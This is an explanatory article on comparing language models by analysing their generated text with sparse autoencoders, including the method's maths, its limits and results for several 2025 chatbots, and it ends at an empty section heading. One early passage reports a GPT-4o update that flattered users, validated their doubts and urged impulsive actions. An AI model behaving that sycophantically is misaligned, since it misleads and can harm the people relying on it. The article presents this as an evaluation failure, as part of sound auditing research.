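# Comparing language models by analyzing their generated text with sparse autoencoders

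## Why compare models through the text they write

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Two models may score alike on standard tests and still write quite differently. For example, one may hedge its claims more or use more tables. Analyzing their generated text with sparse autoencoders can reveal such differences without the analyst first deciding which ones to look for. The analyst gives the same prompts to two or more models, collects the answers, and runs them all through another model whose internal workings can be inspected. A small network attached to that model, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), identifies which of many thousands of concepts each answer contains. If a concept appears far more often in one model's answers than in another's, the models may behave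 differently in that respect, and the analyst then checks whether they do. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in its present form.

### What fixed tests miss

Developers usually assess a model with a fixed set of evaluations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from disposition evaluations, which measure how it tends to behave. Both detect only what their designers chose to measure. Most evaluations concern correctness, as *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) points out, and even the broader ones score models on qualities chosen in advance, such as conciseness or clarity.

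Testing before launch can miss a change in a model's behavior, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the review before launch had included safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, a trial with a small number of users, and automated evaluations of math, coding, chat performance and personality. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's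 early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

Some expert testers said before launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were favorable. The testers had no description of what had changed and no figure for how often it occurred. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that "model diffing", meaning methods that search for differences between two models, could have flagged the update before it reached the public. They compare it to the way programmers review only what changed between two versions of a program. Their remark about GPT-4o is hypothetical, and comparing answers would have caught the flattery only if the prompts had drawn it out.

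People can compare models by reading their answers. Dunlap and colleagues cite interviews in which data analysts said they often judge two models by looking over individual examples. This is impractical for thousands of answers. Several methods in this field have a language model do the reading instead, but Jiang and colleagues object that this grows expensive with the amount of text and that the results can change with the wording of the instructions. Their alternative takes its list of concepts from inside a language model.

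### Tokens, activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates that list using the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written **x**, and has d_model entries. It holds what the model has computed about the token in context, which can include tone or format as well as meaning.

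Single entries of an activation are often hard to interpret because one entry may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction that spans many entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They add that methods like the SAE can recover interpretable concepts even without superposition, so the usefulness of an SAE does not prove the superposition hypothesis.

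The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list:

**a** = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

In words: multiply the activation by a matrix of learned weights, add a learned offset to each result, and apply σ, a function that typically sets negative values to zero. The list **a** has d_SAE entries, more than d_model, and each entry is a latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

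**x̂** = W_dec **a** + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, then adds the results and a fixed offset to get the approximation **x̂**. Together the columns form a dictionary, and the active latents determine which entries the SAE uses to approximate a particular activation.

Training adjusts the weights to make two things small at the same time. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, the quantity to minimize is the average, over a large body of text, of

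‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**a**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents' values, weighted by λ, so each active latent adds to this penalty. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values, setting all others to zero.

Limiting how many latents can be active at once tends to make them readable. Without this limit, an SAE with more latents than the activation has entries could reproduce its input through countless different mixtures of latents, and no single latent would have to stand for anything. When only a few can be active, it helps to devote a latent to a pattern that recurs across many texts. Tokens that activate the same latent then tend to have something in common; Jiang and colleagues give the example of a latent that activates on text about dogs.

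This is only a tendency, because the training objective rewards short and accurate reconstructions, and readability is a by-product. One known failure, feature absorption, matters a good deal when counting concepts. A latent for a general concept may stay at zero because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. If a latent for animals failed to activate on passages about dogs, a count of animal passages would be too low, and the error couldn't be detected from the count alone. Jiang and colleagues list absorption among the weaknesses their method inherits.

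### From a latent to a label

Training doesn't label the latents. To label each one, Jiang and colleagues use an established method. They give a language model ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, and ask it to describe what sets the first ten apart. This description, such as "mentions of dogs", is the latent label. When they relabel latents for more precision, they mark the exact tokens on which the latent is active and tell the labeling model to look at the preceding words too, since the pattern may begin before the marked token. They ask for the most specific and concise property that the activating texts share and the others lack.

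Because a label is inferred from about twenty examples, it can be too broad, too narrow, or based on a coincidence in the sample. Labels can also be missing. Jiang and colleagues found existing descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in the SAE they used. They think the gap may exist because Goodfire, which built the SAE, had removed a significant portion of the features related to harmful content. If so, the missing labels are among those a safety auditor would most want.

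For this reason, a difference in latents is only a lead. The analyst turns it into a hypothesis that one model does something more often than another, then tests the hypothesis with an LLM judge. The judge is a language model that decides whether an answer has a stated property, or which of two answers shows it more. Jiang and colleagues used the first kind of judgment. Kempf and colleagues used the second and let the judge reply that neither answer shows the property. Since the judge works from the text of the answers and not from the latents, it can reject a hypothesis that rests on a bad label.

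But it also introduces errors. A judge's preference may depend on which answer comes first, so Dunlap and colleagues run each judge twice, reversing the order the second time. Kempf and colleagues consider manual checking essential for any finding with serious consequences.

### One reader for every model

Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues want to understand text, and because any language model can process text from any source, they need only one model and one SAE. They chose Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Goodfire had trained the SAE on activations from layer 50 of that model, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Llama serves as the reader model, the model whose activations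 the SAE decomposes, whether or not it wrote the text.

The analyst runs an answer from GPT-5, for example, through the reader model, and the SAE gives the value of every latent at each token. The analyst keeps each latent's highest value and can then compare how often the latent appears in different models' answers. The analyst needs no access to GPT-5 beyond the ability to send it prompts. This matters because the developers of many leading models sell access to the answers but don't release the weights. An outside tester can still compare one of these closed models with its predecessor or a competitor's model, using the same set of labels for all of them.

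The procedure also partly eases the problem with fixed tests. Researchers don't have to think of sycophancy in advance if some latent already responds to flattering text. The SAE learns its concepts from chat logs, and it learns far more of them than a person would list by hand. But it can mark only the concepts it has learned, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge depend on its training data, so it will still miss any other trait.

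The choice of prompts also limits the comparison. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* warns that a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences, and proposes having an LLM agent write new prompts as it investigates. Another limit is that a latent describes the text as the reader model represents it. If an answer from Grok-4 activates a latent for sarcasm, that is evidence that the answer is sarcastic, but it reveals little about the computation inside Grok-4 that produced the answer.

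Other forms of model diffing look inside the models being compared. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains the crosscoder, a single SAE trained on the activations of both models at once. Some of its latents turn out to be shared, and others belong mainly to one model. If the two models have activations of the same size, as a model does before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), researchers can instead train an SAE on the difference between the activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), describes work of this kind. All these methods need the weights of both models, so only a closed model's developers can use them on it. But they may detect a change that never shows in the answers, which Kempf and colleagues state that no comparison of answers can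 do.

### How the approach developed

Researchers had machines describe how two bodies of text differ before they applied the idea to chatbots. People are slow at this task because it can mean reading hundreds of samples, so *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gave it to two models, a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, GPT-3, received five texts from each collection, about as many as its input could hold, and completed a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier then tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the five best became the output. Most later methods also separate proposing from checking.

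A year later Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal. The user states what the comparison is for, such as learning about the side effects of two drugs, so that the system can pass over differences that are real and beside the point. They also defined how valid a description h is:

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over collection A) − (average of T(h, x) over collection B)

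Here T(h, x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how certain human raters are that h is true of the text x. Later studies of language models report a frequency difference of the same form, but they replace the raters' certainty with a yes-or-no verdict from an LLM judge. Zhong and colleagues drew hypotheses from one half of each collection and validated them on the other, to guard against descriptions that fit only the texts they were drawn from. They assembled 675 problems from business, politics, the arts and other fields, including comparisons of one language model's output with another's.

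Dunlap and colleagues focused entirely on that last use. In their system, VibeCheck, one language model proposes traits that separate two models' answers to the same prompts, and a panel of LLM judges scores the answers on each trait.

The SAE version followed in a forum post in August 2025 and a paper that December, which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published in 2026. Jiang and colleagues, who include Dunlap, changed the proposing step. In the earlier systems, a language model proposed each difference after reading a handful of texts. In the SAE version, the reader's SAE scores every text on every latent before anyone asks a question. Language models then label the latents, condense them into hypotheses and judge the result.

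## How the comparison is computed and tested on known differences

Jiang and colleagues first send the same prompts to every model in the comparison. This keeps the subject matter the same. If one model had answered cooking questions and another legal ones, the largest differences would concern food and law and reveal little about the models. To see how chatbots differ in ordinary use, they sampled 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

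The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, then processes each answer without its prompt, though Kempf and colleagues later changed this. Every text must be under 2,048 tokens because Jiang and colleagues ran the SAE through the Goodfire service, which had that limit.

### From answers to frequencies

The SAE takes the reader's activations at layer 50 and produces 65,536 values for each token, one per latent. On average, only 121 latents are active (nonzero) on a token, according to Nick and Lily's forum post *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, which preceded the paper.

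An answer of 300 tokens therefore yields 300 such lists. Jiang and colleagues reduce them to one by keeping, for each latent i, its highest value on any token t of the answer d:

v_i(d) = max over t of a_i(t)

The resulting vector of 65,536 numbers is the SAE embedding of the answer. For comparing models they simplify it further and record only whether each latent is present:

b_i(d) = 1 if v_i(d) > 0, and 0 otherwise

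The frequency of a latent in model A's answers, f_i(A), is the share of those answers in which b_i(d) equals 1. For two models, the difference is

D_i = f_i(A) − f_i(B)

Jiang and colleagues give two versions of the rule for when a latent is present in an answer. In the main text they count answers with more than one activated token, and in an appendix they count answers with at least one. The appendix is right, because the embedding they define keeps only the latent's maximum activation, which shows whether any token activated the latent but not how many did. Kempf and colleagues, who adapted the procedure, also describe the test as whether the maximum exceeds zero.

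To look for what sets one model apart from several others, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency found among the others:

D_i = f_i(target) − max over the other models j of f_i(j)

A small invented example shows both rules at work. Suppose that models A and B each answer four prompts and that the SAE has only three latents. Latent 1 tends to activate on questions put to the user, latent 2 on table formatting and latent 3 on offers of further help. In A's first answer, latent 1 has the values 0, 0.4, 2.1 and 0 on four successive tokens and zero everywhere else, so its entry in the embedding is 2.1. Repeating this for every answer gives the following values:

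| Prompt | A, latent 1 | A, latent 2 | A, latent 3 | B, latent 1 | B, latent 2 | B, latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Frequency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Subtracting B's frequencies from A's gives +0.50 for questions, −0.25 for tables and +0.25 for offers of help. The strength of an activation does not affect these differences, so B's 0.2 for latent 1 on the third prompt counts as much as A's 2.1 on the first.

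If we add a model C with frequencies of 0.50, 0 and 1.00 and make A the target, the difference for questions shrinks to 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, because C also asks them fairly often. The difference for offers of help falls to zero, since both A and C make them in every answer. The difference for tables stays at −0.25, but it now shows only that at least one other model uses tables more than A does. In this case B does, while C never uses them.

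Under the rule for comparing several models, if two models out of ten flattered their users and the other eight didn't, flattery wouldn't count as distinctive of either model, because the other one shares it. An analyst interested in a trait that several models share would need to compare the models in smaller groups.

### From latents to hypotheses

Jiang and colleagues rank the latents by the size of the difference and keep at most 200. They drop any latent with a difference below 0.03, or 30 answers in 1,000. They then relabel the remaining latents using examples from the answers under study. Goodfire's original labels came from general chat logs, so the new ones should fit these answers better.

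Many of the 200 latents overlap. For instance, a polite closing line might activate one latent for courtesy and another for offers of help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, therefore condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. It receives the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" and, for each latent, the new description, a text that activates the latent, a text that doesn't, and the frequency difference.

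Its instructions say that some descriptions are wrong and that it should disregard any that don't match the marked tokens. In the version that Nick and Lily describe, a separate step removed low-scoring latents before the summary. Each hypothesis must list the latents behind it, so an analyst can find the passages it came from. It must also be a sentence that begins "This response" and describes a single answer without naming any model, which lets the judge apply it to any answer.

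The judge checks every answer from every model for the stated property and outputs "no" in unclear cases. Jiang and colleagues recompute the frequency difference from these verdicts, again subtracting the highest frequency among the other models when there are several. They treat a hypothesis as valid if the difference is above one percentage point. They publish these recomputed differences for their hypotheses and use the latents' own frequencies only to find candidates.

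A one-point threshold is low. If 5% of each model's answers had some property, two independent samples of 1,000 answers would often differ by a point or more by chance, since the standard deviation of the difference is about one point. Shared prompts should reduce this noise somewhat. The method also produces differences of 20 or 40 points, which are too large for this noise to explain.

The judge also reads the same answers that suggested the hypotheses, so it can confirm that a difference exists in those answers, but not that it would recur with new prompts. Kempf and colleagues set aside 500 further prompts to test this. Jiang and colleagues rely mainly on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for labeling, summarizing and judging, so the judging step could fail to catch a misunderstanding from an earlier step.

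### Longer answers activate more latents

A latent counts as present if it activates on any token, so a long answer gives it more chances than a short one. Suppose a latent activates on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it appears at least once in an answer of n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a per-token probability of p = 0.001, the latent appears in about 7% of 70-token answers and about 39% of 500-token answers. The frequencies differ by 33 points, eleven times the threshold, even though the two models have the property at the same rate per token.

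The numbers in the example are realistic. With 121 of 65,536 latents active on an average token, the average activation rate is about 0.0018, a little higher than in the example. Kempf and colleagues measured average lengths of 68.1 tokens for a fine-tuned model and 495.8 for its original. Real activations tend to cluster, because a passage about dogs contains many tokens about dogs. This clustering weakens the effect for a given rate but doesn't remove it.

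Answer length can even reverse a comparison. If the model with 70-token answers had twice the other model's rate, 0.002 per token, the latent would appear in only 13% of its answers, compared with 39% for the model with longer answers. By this measure, the model with longer answers would show the property more often, even though the latent appears half as often per token in its text.

Whether this is an error depends on what the comparison is for. A 500-token answer is more likely than a shorter one to contain a disclaimer, and an LLM judge can't correct for length because it will confirm that the disclaimer is there. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model with longer answers is more cautious when it just writes more of everything. Comparing only answers of similar length would help separate the effect of caution from that of length.

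In a reply on the forum post, Nick and Lily explained that they used the maximum because they cared more about the largest extent to which a property occurs in a text than about its average presence. They also wanted to represent each text without incidental facts such as its length. They had not thoroughly investigated the alternatives, and they thought another method would better distinguish a short text where a property occurs once from a long text where it occurs repeatedly.

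The maximum only partly achieves the second aim. Unlike a sum, it doesn't grow merely because a property recurs, but it still depends on length, as the calculation above shows. An average has the opposite fault, because a single offer of help at the end of an answer contributes seven times as much to the average of a 70-token answer as to that of a 490-token one. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computed the presence, maximum, average and sum for each latent and used all four.

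### Recovering a known tone or film genre

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences to check that the ranked latents point to real ones. One test used 500 chatbot answers and versions of them in 13 tones, such as casual or sarcastic. They compared each set of altered answers with the originals to see whether the top latents revealed the tone. In the other test, they compared film descriptions from one IMDb genre with 500 random descriptions from outside that genre.

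GPT-5 scored how closely the labels of the top five latents matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The labels were Goodfire's originals, so the tests cover the ranking of latents but not the relabeling, the summary or the judge.

| True difference | Label of the top latent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Casual tone | Casual slang and informal speech | 1 |
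| Organized tone | Question-and-answer transitions in educational content | 0.5 |
| Imaginative tone | Groups gathering to share stories | 0 |
| Action film | Action plot developments and dramatic confrontations | 1 |
| Romance | "Will they/won't they" writing tropes | 0.5 |
| Musical | Constructing or developing a creative scenario | 0 |

The SAE's average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for one sentence on the main difference. This baseline scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres, so the SAE did about as well on tone and clearly worse on genre. The scoring may also have favored the SAE. GPT-5 was instructed to use the closest match when a text listed several items, which would give the SAE's five labels more chances to match than the baseline's one sentence.

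Jiang and colleagues conclude that both approaches can recover the known differences, and the scores support that. But these cases are easy because a single difference runs through a whole set of texts. Two chatbots usually differ in many small ways at once, and these tests don't show which method would find more of those differences.

The "organized" tone shows how rough the scoring is. Its instruction, which Jiang and colleagues give in an appendix, was to lay out answers as frequently asked questions. A latent for question-and-answer transitions fits such text almost perfectly, yet it scored only 0.5 because its label doesn't mean "organized". Another of the top three latents for this tone was labeled as representing Qt, a software toolkit, and technology terms beginning with Q. It probably responded to the letter Q in front of each question, so the latent was useful, but its label would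 have misled an analyst.

It is unclear how the altered answers were produced. Jiang and colleagues write in one place that GPT-4o rewrote the originals, and in another that Gemini 2.5 Flash generated new answers to the prompts under 14 different instructions and a neutral one. Nick and Lily say that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the rewriting. The method affects whether the test isolates tone, because new answers may also differ in content, which rewriting preserves.

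### Reader size and label quality

Jiang and colleagues repeated the two tests with Google's Gemma 2 2B as the reader and two SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents. These recovered some of the tones and genres, but the average scores were notably worse than with Llama. The drop can't be attributed to any one difference, because Gemma 2 2B belongs to another model family and is far smaller, and the version used had no training in following instructions. The comparison between the two Gemma SAEs is cleaner, and the larger one did better, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that a diverse set of labels matters.

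The researchers separately tested how well a latent and its label agree. They compared the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with one for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. As far as they knew, the two SAEs had the same design, dictionary size and training data. The texts came from three sources: GPT-5's answers to chat prompts, biology abstracts, and the Pile, a large collection of varied writing. From each source they took 1,000 texts and sampled 100 latents that were active in more than a tenth of them. An LLM judge then decided which texts had the property named in each label.

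The measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the texts activating the latent that have the property according to the judge. Recall is the share of the texts with the property that activate the latent. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a latent activates on 200 of 1,000 answers, the judge finds the latent's property in 150, and 120 answers are in both groups. Precision is 120/200 = 0.60, recall is 120/150 = 0.80, and F1 is about 0.69.

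When Jiang and colleagues relabeled the latents separately for each source, the 70B reader had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5's answers, but the two readers were about equal on the biology abstracts and the Pile. The GPT-5 answers most resemble the chat logs on which both SAEs were trained, so a larger reader seems to help mainly on familiar kinds of text, which include the chatbot answers this method compares. The documentation of *InterpEmbed*, the paper's software package, lists both readers and describes the 70B one as the option for "higher quality features".

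In a second run, Jiang and colleagues kept Goodfire's original labels. Scores for the 70B reader were similar across the three sources. Scores for the 8B reader were also fairly stable but varied more from latent to latent. They infer that the labels carry over to new kinds of text, and that raising F1 further will require deeper changes to SAEs, not just a bigger reader. The study covers only common latents. Rare latents may have worse labels, and an auditor may be looking for a rare behavior.

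Some arithmetic shows what imperfect agreement does to a comparison. Let π be the true share of a model's answers with a property. Let s be the probability that the latent activates when the property is there, and q the probability that it activates when the property is absent. The latent's frequency is then sπ + q(1 − π). If s and q are the same for both models, subtracting one frequency from the other gives

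D = (s − q)(π_A − π_B)

In the example above, s is 0.80 and q is 80/850, or about 0.09, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 7. When the error rates are the same for both models, they shrink a true difference but don't create a false one. Unequal error rates can produce a gap between two models that have the property equally often. Longer answers raise q because they contain more tokens on which the latent can activate by mistake, and an unusual style could also raise it. This is a good reason to use the judge's count for the final figure.

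### What the dictionary leaves out

The judge can reject a false difference, but it can't recover one that the latents missed. To test whether the method could find concepts that occur together, Jiang and colleagues hid a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a large collection. The smaller Gemma SAE, which has 16,000 latents, missed the connection between Croatian and emojis, and they found that none of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic". If one chatbot slipped into Croatian more often than another, this SAE would probably have no latent to detect it.

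A dictionary can also lack the concept being searched for but contain a related one. When Jiang and colleagues searched for brief answers, the SAE's best latent was for *instructions requesting* brevity. They scored the ranking of 10,000 chatbot answers by average precision, which is 1 when all the matching texts come first. The SAE scored 0.43, while a search that compared the answers with sample phrases from a language model scored 0.66. Brevity is a property of the whole answer, and a latent's value on a single token may not capture it. This is consistent with Kempf and colleagues' result for the model whose answers had shrunk to 68 tokens, where only the LLM-based comparison reported that the answers were short.

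The SAE did much better than the phrase search on properties that show clearly in individual tokens. It scored 0.53 against 0.13 for answers stuck in a repetitive loop, and 0.73 against 0.37 for answers that switch between languages. A search based on meaning tends to return text *about* repetition, whereas the SAE has latents that activate on repetition itself.

Feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one, can create a false difference between models or hide a real one. Suppose two models write about animals equally often, but one writes mostly about dogs. If the animal latent stays at zero on passages about dogs, that model will seem to mention animals less often. The judge should catch this error when it reads the answers. But absorption can also split a real difference among many narrow latents. Greater flattery, for example, might show up as slightly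 more praise for questions, for plans and for writing samples. If each of these differences is below 0.03, the judge won't receive a hypothesis about flattery and so can't correct the error.

Goodfire removed harmful features, which may explain why about 6% of the latents have no label. The relabeling step can write a new label from examples, but if the service also withholds a latent's values, the comparison cannot include that latent. Either way, the gaps are probably concentrated in the differences that people are most likely to argue about, such as how readily a model insults a group of people or helps with a dangerous request.

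The remaining labels in this area are also coarse. Nick and Lily found 537 latents that all carried the label "Offensive request from the user", and noted that such latents often activate on inoffensive text. Because the labels are identical, an analyst has to read the examples to tell threats from crude jokes. In the same analysis of internet comments, a latent labeled as concerning black holes activated simply on the word "black". An analyst comparing how two models write about race could easily have skipped this latent because its label suggested astronomy.

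## Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine other models

In their largest comparison, Jiang and colleagues looked for what distinguishes a chatbot from its competitors. They gave 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts to ten models from 2025: xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in a standard and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. They then compared each of three target models, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other nine.

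The table lists every hypothesis that the LLM judge confirmed, in shortened wording. Each difference is how often the target model shows the trait minus the highest frequency among the other nine models.

| Target model | Trait of the answer | Difference (points) | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help or interaction | +46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context to clarify what the user wants | +45.6 | GPT-5 |
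| Grok-4 | Adds a disclaimer about reliability or subjectivity | +20.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| Grok-4 | Admits that it may have misunderstood or fallen short | +19.3 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | +38.1 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains malformed characters | +35.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses mathematical or technical symbols | +13.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
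| GPT-OSS-120B | Opens with a direct, concise answer | +2.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens by affirming that it will help, as in "Of course!" | +50.9 | Qwen3-235B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees insincerely or sarcastically, often in role-play | +1.2 | Grok-4 |

Jiang and colleagues publish these differences without the percentages behind them. The differences imply that Grok-4 offers further help in at least 46.3% of its answers, that GPT-5 does so in at most 53.7%, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro opens more than half of its answers with an affirmation. The table leaves out traits that models share, so it would omit any habit that OpenAI had trained equally into GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

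The largest differences are in how answers open, how they close and how they are formatted. A chatbot can repeat these habits whatever the question, so a method that ranks traits by frequency will tend to put them first. It would rank a rare but serious fault far below a common opening such as "Of course!".

### The egg riddle and the claim about ambiguity

Jiang and colleagues illustrate Grok-4's behavior with a riddle. A carton holds six eggs. Someone adds two, then eats one and replaces another that has spoiled. The question is how many eggs "have left the basket".

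The riddle has at least three defensible answers. Two eggs have left the carton, the eaten one and the spoiled one. If the question was meant to be how many eggs remain, the answer is seven, since 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 and the replacement makes up for the spoiled egg. Taken literally, the answer is zero, because the riddle doesn't mention a basket before the question.

Grok-4's response noted the missing basket. It then covered the possibilities that "carton" and "basket" meant the same container and that the user wanted to know how many eggs remained. It ended with the request "give me more context or clarification and I'll reassess", in case neither reading was right.

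That closing sentence fits three of the four hypotheses about Grok-4, because it offers further help, asks for context and allows for a misunderstanding. The differences of 46.3 and 45.6 points therefore probably measure the same habit, especially since GPT-5 is the runner-up in both.

Jiang and colleagues report in their abstract that Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" more often than nine other frontier models, and elsewhere they give the difference as 20 points. The phrase and the number seem to come from different hypotheses, since none of the four confirmed ones quite matches both. The hypothesis with a difference of +20.4 points is about disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The one about admitting a misunderstanding is closer in meaning, but its difference is 19.3 points, which rounds to 19. The one about asking for context is the closest in meaning, but its difference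 is more than twice the reported 20 points.

The claim may still be right. Jiang and colleagues also ran two comparisons without an SAE, and both produced a hypothesis that mentions potential ambiguities, with differences of 17.7 and 17.8 points. But both hypotheses also mention offers to revise the answer, so they don't isolate the handling of ambiguity either. A model that ended every answer with "let me know if you meant something else" would score well on such measures even if it never identified an ambiguity. A better test would compare Grok-4's responses to prompts that people had marked as ambiguous with its responses to clear ones.

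### Malformed characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers

According to the judge, at least 35.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers contain corrupted text. A leading developer is unlikely to have released a model that garbled a third of its answers, and the example in the hypothesis suggests that the corruption has another cause.

The example is a zero with a curved accent above it, followed by "0e2". LaTeX, a typesetting program common in scientific publishing, produces this from the code \u00e2 because it reads "\u" as an instruction to add that accent. The code stands for the letter "â", a common sign of an encoding error. UTF-8, the usual way to store text, uses three bytes for a curly apostrophe, a long dash or a non-breaking hyphen, and the first byte is E2. Software that reads each byte as a separate character turns the first into "â" and the other two into more stray characters.

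If this is what happened, the model wrote ordinary punctuation that was corrupted when the answers were transmitted or saved. The fault could have affected only the service that supplied GPT-OSS-120B's answers, or it could have affected all ten models and shown up mostly in the one that uses the most special characters. The second explanation would fit the separate finding that GPT-OSS-120B uses technical symbols more often than the others, and would make the difference partly a model trait. If reversing the encoding error in the stored answers restores sensible punctuation, the model didn't garble its text.

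The judge couldn't have caught this, since it read the same corrupted text as the SAE. A confirmed hypothesis describes the stored text, including any changes made after the model wrote it. The SAE was still useful, because neither comparison without one reported the malformed characters, and an analyst would want to know about them before trusting any other result.

### VibeCheck and what people prefer

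Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether people like any of these habits. VibeCheck, the LLM-based system from Dunlap and colleagues, connects differences between models to users' votes. Its judges compare each pair of answers on scales called "vibes", such as formal to friendly. On this scale, the score is 1 if the first answer is friendlier, −1 if the second is, and 0 for a tie.

Dunlap and colleagues measure how far the judges agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

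κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree on 73% of pairs when chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. Dunlap and colleagues then use the scores to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer people preferred, and check both predictions on pairs they had set aside.

The doctoral thesis *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), which includes this work, compares VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier study, 200 people each read 100 to 200 examples of answers by humans and GPT-3.5 to the same questions. Their observations yielded ten differences. VibeCheck's top ten descriptions covered eight of these, though three matched the same observation, that GPT-3.5 writes longer and more detailed answers. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Dunlap pairs VibeCheck's finding that GPT-3.5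 is cautious about advice with the readers' finding that its answers contain less bias and harmful information.

VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts and that it keeps more strictly to the question than people do. Dunlap attributes both misses to the GPT model that proposed the differences. An SAE comparison would probably miss the invented facts too, because a false statement can read just like a true one.

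VibeCheck examined human preferences to explain why Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, did about as well with Chatbot Arena's voters as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on traditional benchmarks. It found that Llama used more humor, formatting and examples, commented less on ethics, and used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Voters tended to favor answers with more humor and formatting and less commentary on ethics, which Dunlap believes explains part of Llama's high ranking.

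The accuracy figures limit how far that explanation applies. As a baseline, Dunlap asked GPT-4o to list ten common ways models' answers differ, without showing it the answers.

| Traits used | Identifies the model | Predicts the vote | Judges' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round of proposals | 68.7% | 60.0% | 0.42 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's preset list | 72.1% | 61.1% | 0.51 |

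Further rounds made VibeCheck much better at telling the models apart but no better at predicting votes, which the preset list predicted slightly better. So a trait can distinguish a model very well but matter little to its users. Grok-4's closing offers, likewise, could please people, annoy them or go unnoticed.

Preferences also depend on the task. Humor and expressive emotion correlated with more votes on writing prompts and fewer on science, mathematics and programming prompts, where logical rigor counted most. Dunlap warns that such correlations don't show what causes a preference, since an answer might seem more engaging because it is accurate and clear. VibeCheck's inexpensive judges often make mistakes, and repeated runs can produce different vibes.

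### Two comparisons without an SAE

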